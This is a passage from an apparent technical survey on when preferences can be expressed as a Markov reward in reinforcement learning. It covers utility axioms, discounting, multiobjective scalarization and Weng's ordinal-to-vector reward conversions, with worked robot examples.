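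Independence fails more often in practice. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can violate it. Suppose the delivery robot's designer wants as many deliveries as possible but allows at most 0.1 bumps a day on average. The slow route yields 5 deliveries a day and no bumps, and the fast route yields 8 deliveries and 0.2 bumps, so she prefers the slow one. Now suppose a fair coin decides each morning whether the robot goes out at all. The slow route then averages 2.5 deliveries and no bumps, while the fast route averages 4 deliveries and 0.1 bumps. Both are within the limit, so she now prefers the fast route, although neither route has changed.

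A person's preferences meet the first four conditions in the table exactly when each trajectory has a utility and she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh construct them by giving the best outcome 1 and the worst 0; the rest follow from break-even points. If the designer is indifferent between a certain late delivery and a lottery with a 98 percent chance of a punctual one and a 2 percent chance of an injury, a late delivery has utility 0.98. The dangerous policy, which is punctual on six days out of ten, has an expected utility of only 0.6, so she prefers a policy that is always late. Her ranking of the three outcomes alone didn't determine this choice.

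Break-even points measure the strength of a preference by how much risk a person would accept to get the option she prefers, while the Bradley-Terry model measures it by how often her answers contradict each other. The two measures need not agree.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalises the utility theorem in the proof checker Lean. It also proves that, under specified conditions, the ranking produced by a learned reward model is complete and transitive. This doesn't show that the person's own preferences are complete and transitive, because giving every option a number always produces such a ranking.

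### From one number per trajectory to one per step

One simple way to turn utilities for whole trajectories into rewards for steps is to define each step's reward as the utility it adds to the trajectory so far. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward hypothesis then follows trivially from the four lottery conditions. However, this reward can depend on everything that has happened, so computing it may require remembering all of it. A Markov reward, which depends only on the present step, requires an additional condition on time.

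Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use memorylessness. Write *t*·L for a step *t* followed by the lottery L. Memorylessness means that putting *t* in front never changes the ranking of the continuations. So u(*t*·L) and u(L), both taken as functions of L, are expected utilities for the same preferences, and such utilities can differ only in zero and unit. Hence

u(*t*·L) = r(*t*) + m(*t*) u(L), with m(*t*) > 0.

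The shift in the zero is the reward for the step, and the change of unit is a multiplier on everything that follows.

Bowling and colleagues use a condition they call temporal γ-indifference. Each step *t* has a number γ(*t*) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B, the person is indifferent between these two mixtures:

- *t*·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(*t*)), and otherwise B;
- *t*·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(*t*)), and otherwise A.

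Putting *t* in front of both A and B multiplies the strength of her preference between them by γ(*t*). When γ(*t*) is 1 and two runs are equally likely, she does not mind which one *t* delays, even if one is far better.

The proof sets the utility of the empty trajectory to 0 and defines r(*t*) as the utility of the step alone. The time condition comes in when B is the empty trajectory. Equating the expected utilities of the two mixtures and multiplying by 1 + γ(*t*) gives

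u(*t*·A) = r(*t*) + γ(*t*) u(A).

Applying this step by step makes the utility of any trajectory a discounted sum of Markov rewards. The two time conditions are nearly the same. Bowling and colleagues prove that their condition becomes equivalent to memorylessness if γ(*t*) can be any non-negative number, which allows later events to count for more than earlier ones.

Neither condition gives the single fixed discount factor of the standard model, which requires γ(*t*) to be the same for every step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh get a plain sum, with every multiplier equal to 1, from a stronger condition called additivity. It says that replacing one opening with another leaves a ranking unchanged, even when only some of the trajectories in a lottery have that opening. For example, additivity makes a fair coin flip between *t*·τ and the empty trajectory exactly as good as one between *t* alone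 and τ. In utilities, r(*t*) + m(*t*)u(τ) = r(*t*) + u(τ), so m(*t*) is 1 whenever u(τ) is not 0. A fixed discount then comes from the chance that a run ends. If the robot has a 10 percent chance of stopping for good after each step, the expected plain sum equals a sum discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step.

The theorems also differ in scope. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh assume the states and transition probabilities of a Markov decision process, while Bowling and colleagues need only a record of observations and actions. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some time onward, its record so far is always at least as good as the other's. This definition covers tasks that end, tasks that continue forever and tasks scored by average reward. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) stress that this way of ranking policies by their outcomes is a choice,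 and that alternatives remain largely unexplored.

Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that builds the reward and discount from a person's rankings and break-even points. It needs these judgments only for single steps and for the same steps done twice in a row. If a step has utility 1 and doing it twice has utility 1.9, then γ for that step is 0.9. The algorithm assumes that the five conditions hold.

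### Two rooms and one battery

Suppose rooms A and B open onto the same corridor, and each holds a spare battery. The robot needs only one. Starting from the corridor, a trip to either room and back is worth 1, but making both trips is also worth only 1.

No Markov reward based on the robot's location fits these values. Let *a* be the total reward for going into A and out again, and *b* the total for B, however the designer divides them between the steps. Each single trip must be worth 1, so *a* = *b* = 1. With γ = 0.9 and two steps per trip, the two trips together earn 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.81. They earn the required 1 only if γ is 0. A discount that varies from step to step could be 0 on these trips alone, but then nothing after the first trip would count towards the total, and the robot could run into somebody in the corridor without lowering it.

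Memorylessness fails here because the value of a trip to B depends on whether the robot has already been to A. Before any trip, the designer prefers going to B over waiting in the corridor. After a trip to A she is indifferent, although the robot stands in the same place with the same options. A plain sum of rewards can't represent her preferences over lotteries either. It gives a coin toss between A and B the same expected value, (*a* + *b*)/2, as a coin toss between both rooms and neither, but she prefers the first because it always brings a battery.

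Adding memory to the state solves this problem. If the state records whether the robot already has a battery, the designer can reward the trip that brings the first one and give nothing for the second. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines, which do this systematically by using a small automaton to track the relevant past. Standard learning algorithms can then treat the reward as Markov. For tasks whose steps have to happen in a certain order, *RLAF* (2025) uses an automaton instead of a person to generate the comparisons.

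Someone still has to know which past events the state should record. Storing the entire past makes the number of states grow exponentially with its length, and even one yes-or-no record for each of ten rooms multiplies the number of states by 1,024. The person comparing clips must also see these records, because a two-second clip of the robot entering room B does not show whether it has already been to room A. The theory in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives each whole trajectory a number, without assuming that this number splits into rewards for individual steps.

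A single reward function can also fail when the right choice at one step depends on the choice at another. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no Markov reward. In one of its examples, a robot turns left or right at each of two crossings, and only routes with one turn each way are acceptable. Left-right and right-left together contain the same four turns as left-left and right-right, so the two pairs have equal total rewards. The acceptable routes therefore cannot both score higher than both of the others. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a task has a Markov reward and construct one if it does.

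### Where a scalarization acts

Weng distinguishes three places where a scalarization function *f* can act. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes when each is suitable.

| *f* acts on | Score of a policy | A suitable case |
|---|---|---|
| The reward at each step | Expected value of Σ γᵗ *f*(rₜ) | A car whose every impact does its own damage |
| The return of each trajectory | Expected value of *f*(Σ γᵗ rₜ) | A patient who undergoes a treatment once |
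| The expected return | *f*(expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ) | A company that processes many videos a day and cares about averages |

A weighted sum gives the same score in all three places, but other functions generally do not. Suppose *f* is the minimum of two objectives, one policy always returns (1, 0), and another always returns (0, 1). Each policy scores 0. If a fair coin chooses between them, every trajectory still has a minimum of 0, so the score is 0 when *f* acts on trajectories. But the expected return is (0.5, 0.5), so the score is 0.5 when *f* acts on expectations.

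The score of 0.5 violates independence. P and Q are equally good, so replacing P with Q in a lottery should make no difference. A coin toss between P and Q should therefore be exactly as good as Q alone, which scores 0.

Taking the minimum of a trajectory's totals satisfies the four lottery conditions, because the score is an expected utility, but it violates the condition on time. After a step worth (1, 0), a person who wants a high minimum prefers (0, 1) next, and after (0, 1) she prefers (1, 0). A Markov reward can express this preference if the state includes the running totals. Taking the minimum at each step requires no memory, but it may not capture what she wants. A robot that alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) scores 0 at every step, even when its totals are balanced.

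A reward function cannot express the minimum of expected returns, even if the reward depends on the entire past. Any such reward gives a coin toss between P and Q the average of their two values. The toss's score of 0.5 under the minimum depends on both possible outcomes, but a reward can depend only on the outcome that happens.

Weng wrote that nonlinear functions generally make sense only when applied to expected returns, though he gave a justification for applying them to trajectories when comparing policies by which is more likely to do better. Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem may need nonlinear functions in all three places at once. In their example, three workers share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. A day on the most toxic task gives the most skilled worker an average dose of 17.5, the next 28 and the least skilled 56. The curve for immediate harm reaches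 its midpoint at 25 a day, so considering only immediate harm favours giving that task to the most skilled worker every day. But over a 30-day month that worker would accumulate 525, which is above the midpoint of 400 on the curve for longer exposure. A schedule that accounts for only daily or only longer-term exposure can therefore harm someone through the other.

### Multiobjective goals that one reward cannot express

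A designer with a nonlinear goal might hope that some ingenious reward would express it, even if no weighted sum of her objectives does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove otherwise for goals that rank policies by their expected returns on each objective. If any Markov reward ranks all policies as the goal does, in the same environment and with the same discount factor, then some weighted sum of the objectives' rewards does so too. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out four natural goals:

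- give one objective strict priority and use the next only to break ties;
- make the worst-scoring objective as high as possible;
- reach as many thresholds as possible, one for each objective;
- maximise one objective once another has reached its threshold.

The degenerate cases are those in which the extra structure does no work, for instance when every policy already meets the threshold.

The result depends on requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly. A reward that makes one chosen deterministic policy optimal always exists, such as one that gives 1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other. Such a reward could select even Moderate, the balanced delivery policy that no weights could select. But the designer must already know the policy, and the reward ranks the alternatives by how closely they imitate it. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because learners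 in complex environments seldom reach the best policy, so the order of the imperfect ones matters. For P and Q, no Markov reward meets even the weaker standard. The coin toss has the highest minimum of expected returns, but its value under any Markov reward is the average of the values of P and Q, so it can never be the only best choice.

Skalse and Abate prove a related result about risk. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. A cautious person might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists usually model such caution by applying a curved function, such as a logarithm, to the return, but no second Markov reward can have that curved function as its return.

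The same theorem also shows when a learner can recover the reward without lotteries. If the person has a Markov reward and the learner knows the discount factor, a complete and error-free ranking of all conceivable trajectories determines the reward up to its unit and a constant. But many of these trajectories can never occur in the environment. Skalse and Abate note that in a tree-shaped environment, where the robot cannot return to an earlier state, very different returns can rank the possible trajectories in the same order.

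Some goals concern what the robot is able to do rather than what it actually does. In any one town, a reward function can express the goal "always be able to get back to the depot", but no single reward function expresses it in every town. The designer would have to work out which places the robot can return from in each new town.

Vector rewards can express some tasks that scalar rewards cannot. Miura (2023) shows in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a multidimensional reward can characterise every non-degenerate set of acceptable deterministic policies. Bowling and colleagues add that expressing these additional tasks requires violating at least one of their five conditions.

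### Objectives with different discount factors

Even a weighted sum can fail if the objectives discount the future at different rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The person adds the two values.

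| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same values and puts off work again. This repeats every day, so the person ends up following the worst plan in the table.

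Pitis proves that no choice of weights avoids the problem in general. The proof assumes the lottery conditions and two others. The first is that two options that are equally good under every objective must be equally good overall. The second is that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions must match tomorrow's preferences. By a theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955, the first of these makes the combined value a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. After one step, the future part of this sum is w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are now the values from tomorrow on. A Markov reward with its own discount factor γ requires that part to be γ(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂). Since V₁ and V₂ can vary separately, γ would have to equal both γ₁ and γ₂.

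Multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount factor at every step fixes the problem. After one day, play has weight 0.5 and work has 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while another day of play before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the person goes to work as planned. This adds only one number per objective to the state, far less than a record of the whole past. But the first day's weights determine the weights on every later day, even if the person's priorities change. Pitis therefore also proposes letting the influence of old weights fade, which gives up a little consistency.

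### Is a scalar reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues argue that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. According to a reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Silver and colleagues hold that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and both risk-seeking and risk-averse attitudes. They regard multiobjective methods as solutions to special cases.

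A Markov reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and for goals based on expected returns, these are the only combinations it can represent. It can also represent trade-offs over time for a single objective, or for several objectives with the same discount factor. If the discount factors differ, representing these trade-offs requires Pitis's extra numbers. A Markov reward can represent caution expressed as a curved utility function if the state includes the return so far.

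With extra memory, a reward function can make the best policy in Bowling and colleagues' variance-penalty example optimal, but it cannot reproduce the whole ranking of policies. Their claim that memory also handles a penalty on variance is therefore only partly right. Suppose a policy's score is its mean return minus its variance. A certain return of 0 scores 0, and so does an even chance of 2 or 0, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Independence requires a coin toss between these two equally good options to be just as good as either, but it has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75, so it scores −0.25.

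The scalar view is much stronger if rewards may depend on the past. Anyone whose preferences meet the four lottery conditions then has a scalar reward that expresses them, so the two rooms, the mismatched discount factors and the minimum over a trajectory are no longer counterexamples. The only remaining counterexamples are preferences that break the lottery conditions, and a defender can call these irrational. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give the usual argument for independence, which supposes that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If the coin replaced both options with the same outcome, the choice makes no difference, and otherwise the original preference should stand. By this reasoning, the designer with the limit on bumps should not switch to the fast route just because the robot sometimes stays in its depot.

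She might reasonably answer that her limit covers the whole year, and that quiet days lower the year's total. But if she treats the year as one long trajectory and penalises the actual number of bumps above the limit, her preferences satisfy independence, and a reward that keeps a running count can express them. Over many days the actual average is usually close to the expected one, so the robot would behave much as it would under a limit on the expected average.

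The argument also depends on which kinds of randomness the independence axiom covers. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the axiom only to randomness in the environment, not to an agent's own random choices, so someone can consistently value tossing a coin between P and Q for its own sake. If the town tosses the coin instead of the robot, the randomness is part of the environment and the axiom still applies.

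A single reward function still cannot express strict priorities, though a very large penalty for injuries approximates them when the risks are not too small. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent can lose by following a scalar approximation. Even when a suitable reward exists, learning from comparisons may not find it, because most methods fit a Markov reward to whatever state the designer has given them. Converting unknown rewards into objectives has the same limitation. It would work for the designer who needs one battery only if the state records whether the robot already has a battery.

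## Converting unknown rewards into a vector of objectives

A designer may be unable to assign numerical rewards even when a single reward function can express her preferences. Maximum likelihood estimation infers these numbers from her answers. Weng instead leaves them unknown and gives each policy a vector. If one policy's vector Pareto-dominates another's, the first policy has the higher value under every reward function consistent with her stated preferences.

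### What the learner has to know

The conversion assumes that rewards are Markov, that policies are judged by their expected discounted sum of rewards, and that the reward can take only a limited number of values, *d*. The learner must also know which state-action pairs share a value, so that only the values themselves are unknown.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) analyses a method that scores actions by how often they win comparisons rather than by their average return. The method ranks actions correctly when outcomes are certain, but when outcomes depend on chance, it can prefer an action with a lower average return.

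Most of the work is in determining which pairs share a value, because someone has to sort everything the robot can do into *d* groups before learning starts. There is often a natural way to group them. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) describes a robot crossing hostile ground whose zones are safe, mildly dangerous, dangerous or very dangerous. *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor* (Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier) mentions a doctor who will say that a patient is in a critical condition or doing well, but is unlikely to give the condition a number.

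However, later answers cannot correct a sorting mistake, such as putting scraping a kerb and hitting a pedestrian in the same group. If the designer is unsure about a group, she can split it, which adds one unknown value and one entry to the vector. She could even give every state-action pair its own group, but she would then have to rank thousands of groups.

### Knowing the order of the values

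Suppose the delivery robot's steps fall into three groups, bad, neutral and good, with unknown rewards x₁ < x₂ < x₃. Weng first represents a bad step by the vector (1, 0, 0), a neutral one by (0, 1, 0) and a good one by (0, 0, 1). The vector value of a policy is then (n₁, n₂, n₃), its expected discounted counts of bad, neutral and good steps, and its ordinary value is still x₁n₁ + x₂n₂ + x₃n₃.

Pareto dominance doesn't work on these counts. It treats a higher entry as better, but a higher first entry means more bad steps. Also, if the task never ends, every policy's counts add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. If two different vectors have the same total, neither can dominate the other, so no two policies with different counts could be ranked.

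The solution is to count the steps that reach each level or a better one. The *k*-th entry of the decumulative vector is

Nₖ = nₖ + nₖ₊₁ + … , up to the count for the highest level.

The learner can convert the unknown rewards one step at a time, by giving a bad step the vector reward (1, 0, 0), a neutral step (1, 1, 0) and a good step (1, 1, 1). These vector rewards define an ordinary multiobjective decision process.

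To see why dominance now works, write each count as a difference, nₖ = Nₖ − Nₖ₊₁, where the entry after the last is 0. Then

value = Σ xₖnₖ = Σ xₖ(Nₖ − Nₖ₊₁).

Each Nₖ after the first appears twice in this sum, once multiplied by xₖ and once by −xₖ₋₁. Collecting the terms, a rearrangement known as summation by parts, gives

value = x₁N₁ + (x₂ − x₁)N₂ + (x₃ − x₂)N₃ + … .

Weng states this identity as a lemma. Every gap is positive because the reward values are ordered, and N₁ is the total, which is the same for every policy. So if one policy is at least as high as another in every entry and higher in at least one, it has the higher value for any reward values in that order.

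The converse also holds, because a policy that is lower in some entry after the first has the lower value when the reward gap for that entry is large and the others are small. Dominance therefore ranks every pair of policies that can be ranked from the order of the rewards alone.

Here are three policies with γ = 0.9. The last two columns set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* (Weng, 2012) shows that this is harmless for a task like this one.

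| Policy | Bad, neutral, good steps | Decumulative vector | Value if neutral = 0.2 | Value if neutral = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 6, 3 | 10, 9, 3 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| B | 3, 2, 5 | 10, 7, 5 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| C | 2, 6, 2 | 10, 8, 2 | 3.2 | 6.8 |

A dominates C because it has one fewer bad step and one more good step. Its total reward is therefore higher by (x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂), the difference between the rewards for a good step and a bad one. We can discard C without knowing the value of any reward.

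The difference between A and B is 2(x₂ − x₁) − 2(x₃ − x₂), so A is better if moving from bad to neutral matters more than moving from neutral to good, and B is better if it matters less. The order of the rewards doesn't determine which move matters more, so the learner can't rank A and B until it asks another question or adopts a rule for choosing under uncertainty. It can't rank B and C either, because C is better when x₂ − x₁ is more than three times x₃ − x₂.

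Filling such gaps with plausible numbers such as 0, 1 and 2 is risky, because other numbers in the same order can favor a different policy. Weng's 2011 paper gives a small example. In one state, an agent can take a safe action, which earns a small reward and changes nothing, or a bold one, which earns a big reward. Half the time the bold action leads to a second state, where the agent earns nothing for one step before it returns. With a discount factor of 0.5 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, always being bold is worth 3.2 and always playing safe is worth 2. With rewards of 0, 9 and 10, always being bold is worth 16 and always playing safe is worth 18.

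The decumulative vectors are (2, 2, 0) for playing safe and (2, 1.6, 1.6) for being bold. Compared with being bold, playing safe gains 0.4 times the lower reward gap and loses 1.6 times the upper one, so it is better only when the lower gap is more than four times the upper. With only two reward levels there is a single gap, so any two numbers in the right order rank the policies identically.

### Knowing only a ranking of trajectories

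Sometimes the designer cannot even order the groups. In Weng's navigation example, single moves may be hard to compare, although whole routes are easy to judge. His second transformation therefore starts from *d* ranked trajectories instead of *d* ranked values.

Suppose there are three groups of steps, with unknown rewards *a*, *b* and *c* in no known order. The designer ranks three runs of three steps each, without discounting:

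| Run | Steps of type a, b, c | Value | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2, 1, 0 | r₁ = 2*a* + *b* | lowest |
| h₂ | 0, 2, 1 | r₂ = 2*b* + *c* | middle |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 2 | r₃ = *a* + 2*c* | highest |

Everything the robot does can be described as a combination of these runs. Four copies of h₃ plus one of h₂ contain four steps of type a, two of type b and nine of type c. Subtracting two copies of h₁ leaves exactly nine steps of type c, so 9*c* = 4r₃ + r₂ − 2r₁. The same method gives the other two rewards, 9*a* = 4r₁ − 2r₂ + r₃ and 9*b* = r₁ + 4r₂ − 2r₃.

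In general, let H be the matrix whose columns are the count vectors of the ranked runs. If the columns are linearly independent, meaning that no run's counts are a combination of the others', H has an inverse. A policy with count vector *n* then has the coefficients *w* = H⁻¹*n* on the runs. With *x* for the vector of unknown rewards and *r* for the vector of run values,

value = *x* · *n* = *x* · H*w* = *r* · *w*.

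The learner knows the order of the entries of *r*, so summation by parts applies again. With W for the decumulative vector of *w*,

value = r₁W₁ + (r₂ − r₁)W₂ + (r₃ − r₂)W₃ + … .

This is Weng's second lemma. As before, the learner can attach the vectors directly to steps:

| Step | Coefficients on h₁, h₂, h₃ | Vector reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | (4, −2, 1)/9 | (3, −1, 1)/9 |
| b | (1, 4, −2)/9 | (3, 2, −2)/9 |
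| c | (−2, 1, 4)/9 | (3, 5, 4)/9 |

Type *c* dominates the other two, so it is the best kind of step, although the designer never compared single steps. Types *a* and *b* remain unranked because her ranking of the runs doesn't determine their order. The rewards (0, 1, 3) give the three runs values of 1, 5 and 6, and the rewards (1, 0, 3) give them values of 2, 3 and 7. Both sets of rewards agree with her ranking, but they put *a* and *b* in opposite orders.

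Policies can be easier to rank than the steps they consist of. If we read the counts of policies A and B from the first example as counts of types a, b and c, A's vector becomes (30, 26, 1)/9 and B's becomes (30, 26, 19)/9, so B dominates. B also scores higher under both reward functions just mentioned, by 17 to 15 under one and by 18 to 10 under the other. B's counts are A's plus two copies of h₃ minus two copies of h₂, and the designer has already said that h₃ is better than h₂.

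If the ranked runs are single steps, H is the identity matrix and the second transformation reduces to the first. Otherwise, the second transformation needs exactly *d* independent runs in one unbroken ranking, and the matrix cannot include any further comparisons the designer makes. It also assumes her ranking has no mistakes. In a Bradley-Terry fit, several careful answers can outweigh a careless one, but here a single swapped pair gives one of the gaps the wrong sign, and every conclusion that relies on that gap may be false.

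### Runs of different lengths

Both proofs require the first entry to be the same for everything the learner compares, because it multiplies the lowest value, x₁ or r₁, which may be positive or negative. Weng's 2012 paper proves that the counts add up to 1/(1 − γ) in a task that never ends, and to (1 − γʰ)/(1 − γ) over *h* steps. The first entry therefore cancels for endless tasks and for runs of equal length. But many real tasks end when the robot arrives, so runs can differ in length and the first entry may not cancel.

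Suppose every step home costs the robot something: 1 on smooth pavement, 2 on cobbles and 3 on stairs. A short run takes three steps on pavement. A long run takes the same three steps and then one on cobbles and one on stairs. Without discounting, the short run is worth −3 and the long one −8. The order from worst to best is stairs, cobbles, pavement, which gives these decumulative vectors:

- short run: (3, 3, 3)
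- long run: (5, 4, 3)

The long run dominates but is worse, because its two extra steps raise the first entry, which is multiplied by −3.

Adding a constant to every reward normally leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because every policy collects the constant equally often. In the 2012 paper, Weng remarks that this fails if the process can reach a final state where no action follows. Adding 3 to each reward in the example makes the steps worth 2, 1 and 0, and the longer run then has the higher total, 7 to 6.

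The comparison can be repaired by having the robot take empty steps after it arrives until both runs are equally long. "Nothing happens" then becomes its own level, with a reward of 0. Since every movement here has a negative reward, the new level goes at the top of the order. The short run, with two empty steps added, has the vector (5, 5, 5, 2), and the long run has (5, 4, 3, 0), so the short run now dominates. In a discounted task with no fixed end, the empty steps continue forever.

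The neutral level comes from Weng's 2011 paper, which includes the axiom that adding a neutral step to a run doesn't change how good the run is. With such a level, the learner can leave out the empty steps. For each level above neutral, it counts the steps at that level or better. For each level below neutral, it counts the steps at that level or worse and puts a minus sign on the count. The short run then gets (0, 0, −3) and the long run (−1, −2, −5). Either way, the designer also has to decide where "nothing happens" belongs in her order.

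When the designer ranks trajectories, the trajectories must also have the same number of steps, a requirement missing from Weng's statement of the second result. With equal lengths, every type of step has the same first entry, as with the 3/9 above. If the lengths differ, the first entries differ too, and the conclusion can be wrong even when the policies themselves run forever.

Suppose there are two types of step, *a* and *b*, and the designer ranks a run of two *a*-steps below a run of one *b*-step. The vectors are (½, 0) for *a* and (1, 1) for *b*, so *b* dominates. But the rewards *a* = −1 and *b* = −1.5 also fit her ranking, since two *a*-steps total −2, which is less than −1.5. Under these rewards, a policy that always takes *a*-steps is better. She may have ranked the second run higher only because it was shorter.

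Padding also works here. We add one empty step to the shorter run and include a run of two empty steps in the ranking, since there are now three types of step. If she puts that run at the top, the vectors become (½, 0, 0) for a and (½, ½, −½) for b, which correctly leaves a and b unranked. Alternatively, she may say that even her lowest-ranked run is better than nothing happening. Then r₁ is positive, and the first entry can stay in the vector as an ordinary objective.

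### What an objective means after the conversion

Weng lists three usual meanings of an objective: a criterion that one person cares about, such as the duration or cost of a trip; a quantity such as the probability of success when outcomes are uncertain; and the payoff of one of several agents. The conversion adds a fourth meaning, in which each objective is the number of steps that reach a certain reward level, and its weight is the gap between that level and the one below.

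For policies A and B, the two objectives that matter are "steps that are not bad" and "good steps". Every good step counts toward both objectives, which the designer doesn't pursue as separate aims. In Drago and colleagues' work, the objectives are distinct aims that an engineer has to identify and explain to the person before asking for comparisons. The number of objectives in Weng's conversion depends only on how finely the designer has graded the steps.

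Some undominated policies can never be her favourite, just as no weights selected Moderate. Suppose a fourth policy, D, has the vector (10, 7.9, 3.9). Neither A nor B dominates D, but choosing between them by a fair coin toss gives the vector (10, 8, 4), which dominates D. So under any admissible rewards, either A or B beats D. Weng describes a Pareto-optimal policy as one that is optimal for some admissible rewards, but this example shows that the description is true only if policies may randomise.

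### Ordinal rewards before the conversion

The unit vectors and decumulative sums come from Weng's earlier work on ordinal rewards, which have an order but no size. The 2011 paper defines a decision process in which each step earns a level on an ordered scale, and considers several ways of comparing the resulting counts. Dominance over cumulated counts is an uncontroversial minimum requirement, but it leaves too many pairs unranked. A lexicographic order ranks every pair by comparing counts at the best level first and using the next level only to break ties. However, one extra step at the best level would then outweigh a hundred at the second best.

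Weng proposed measuring steps against a reference point, a collection of steps that might come from an acceptable route or a policy already in use. The reward of a level is then the share of reference steps that it matches or beats. The best policy is the one whose steps most often match or beat a random step from the reference.

With policy C as the reference, a bad step is worth 0.2, a neutral one 0.8 and a good one 1. A step drawn at random from A, with earlier steps more likely because of discounting, matches or beats one from C 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a step from B. With B as the reference, the figures are 69 percent for B and 63 percent for A. The choice of reference therefore determines which policy ranks higher, and Weng concedes that choosing a reference may be no easier than choosing numerical rewards. A reference does help interpret conventional rewards,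 since evenly spaced ones are equivalent to a reference that contains every level equally often. Under those rewards, A and B tie.

The 2012 paper replaces the reference point with a quantile. The designer picks a percentage, such as 25. The learner sorts each policy's steps from worst to best and looks for the policy with the best step at that percentage. At 25 percent, A's step is neutral and B's is bad, so A wins. At 60 percent, A's step is still neutral but B's is good, so B wins. This method uses no numeric rewards, and a policy never ranks below one it dominates.

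Comparing policies by their medians violates independence. Suppose one policy gives the best of three levels 52 percent of the time and the worst otherwise, while another gives the middle level 62 percent of the time and the worst otherwise. The first has the better median. Now suppose a fair coin decides between each of these policies and a third, which gives the worst level 60 percent of the time and the middle level otherwise. The median is now the worst level for the first mixture and the middle level for the second, so the preference reverses. As a result, the best policy can depend on where the robot starts, although Weng proves that each starting state has a best policy that needs neither memory nor randomness.

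### Later uses

One line of work kept the assumption of hidden numeric rewards and used the vectors to reduce the number of questions asked. *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Weng and Zanuttini, 2013) treats the admissible rewards as a polytope, a region with flat faces. The known order gives the first faces, and each answer from a tutor can add another. Unlike the matrix H, a polytope can incorporate any number of comparisons. The algorithm consults the tutor only when necessary, and it finds an optimal policy with a number of questions at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

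Weng and colleagues then allowed the tutor to make mistakes. Their learner fits a Bradley-Terry model to her comparisons of count vectors and queries her again only when the model cannot confidently predict the answer. On random test problems with 20 reward levels, the average loss compared with learning from the true rewards was below 1 percent. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy also use vector values, but they generate the candidate policies without involving the user.

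Some game-playing programs simulate many continuations of each move and average the results. In a platform game, such a program may stand still instead of jumping over a gap, because a few simulated deaths pull down the average for jumping. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) also counts how often each move reaches each reward level, but instead of taking an expectation, it picks the move most likely to beat a random alternative.

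Like other rules that count wins, this one can reject the move with the higher average score. That loses information if the scores measure real utility, but if someone made up the scores, the average may reflect only the numbers they picked.

*Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) applies this to learning. For every state and action, the learner stores a vector of discounted counts of reward levels, updated as Weng's unit vectors would be. It ranks actions by their chance of earning a better reward level than an alternative. On several standard test problems, it did about as well as learning from numerical rewards.

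Part of their motivation was that, in medicine, no number of cured patients should make up for a death. Under Weng's assumptions, some number always does, because every gap between levels is finite. But ranking by wins doesn't rule this out either. This kind of rule favoured the delivery policy that injured somebody on four days out of ten.

The decumulative split is also used to train language models. *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) trains a model on scores from 1 to 10 that a second language model gives to its responses. These scores are noisy. When the second model scored the same eight responses 16 times, the median agreement between its rankings was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. *ODRPO* splits each score into ten yes-or-no rewards, for scoring at least 1, at least 2 and so on. A score of 7 becomes seven ones followed by three zeros, which is the decumulative vector of a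 single step at level 7.

A common training method subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Patel and colleagues do this separately at every threshold and add the results, so a stray score affects only the thresholds it wrongly crosses. The best version, which also gives more weight to thresholds the model passes about half the time, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's mean score on three benchmarks from 0.469 to 0.481.

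That gain is modest, and it changes the goal. If all gaps between scores are equal, adding up the ten rewards unchanged gives back the original score. Dividing each reward by the standard deviation at its threshold makes the gaps unequal, and they vary from one group of responses to the next. But no weight is negative, so within a group a response with a higher score never gets a lower total.

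## Choosing a policy and the next question

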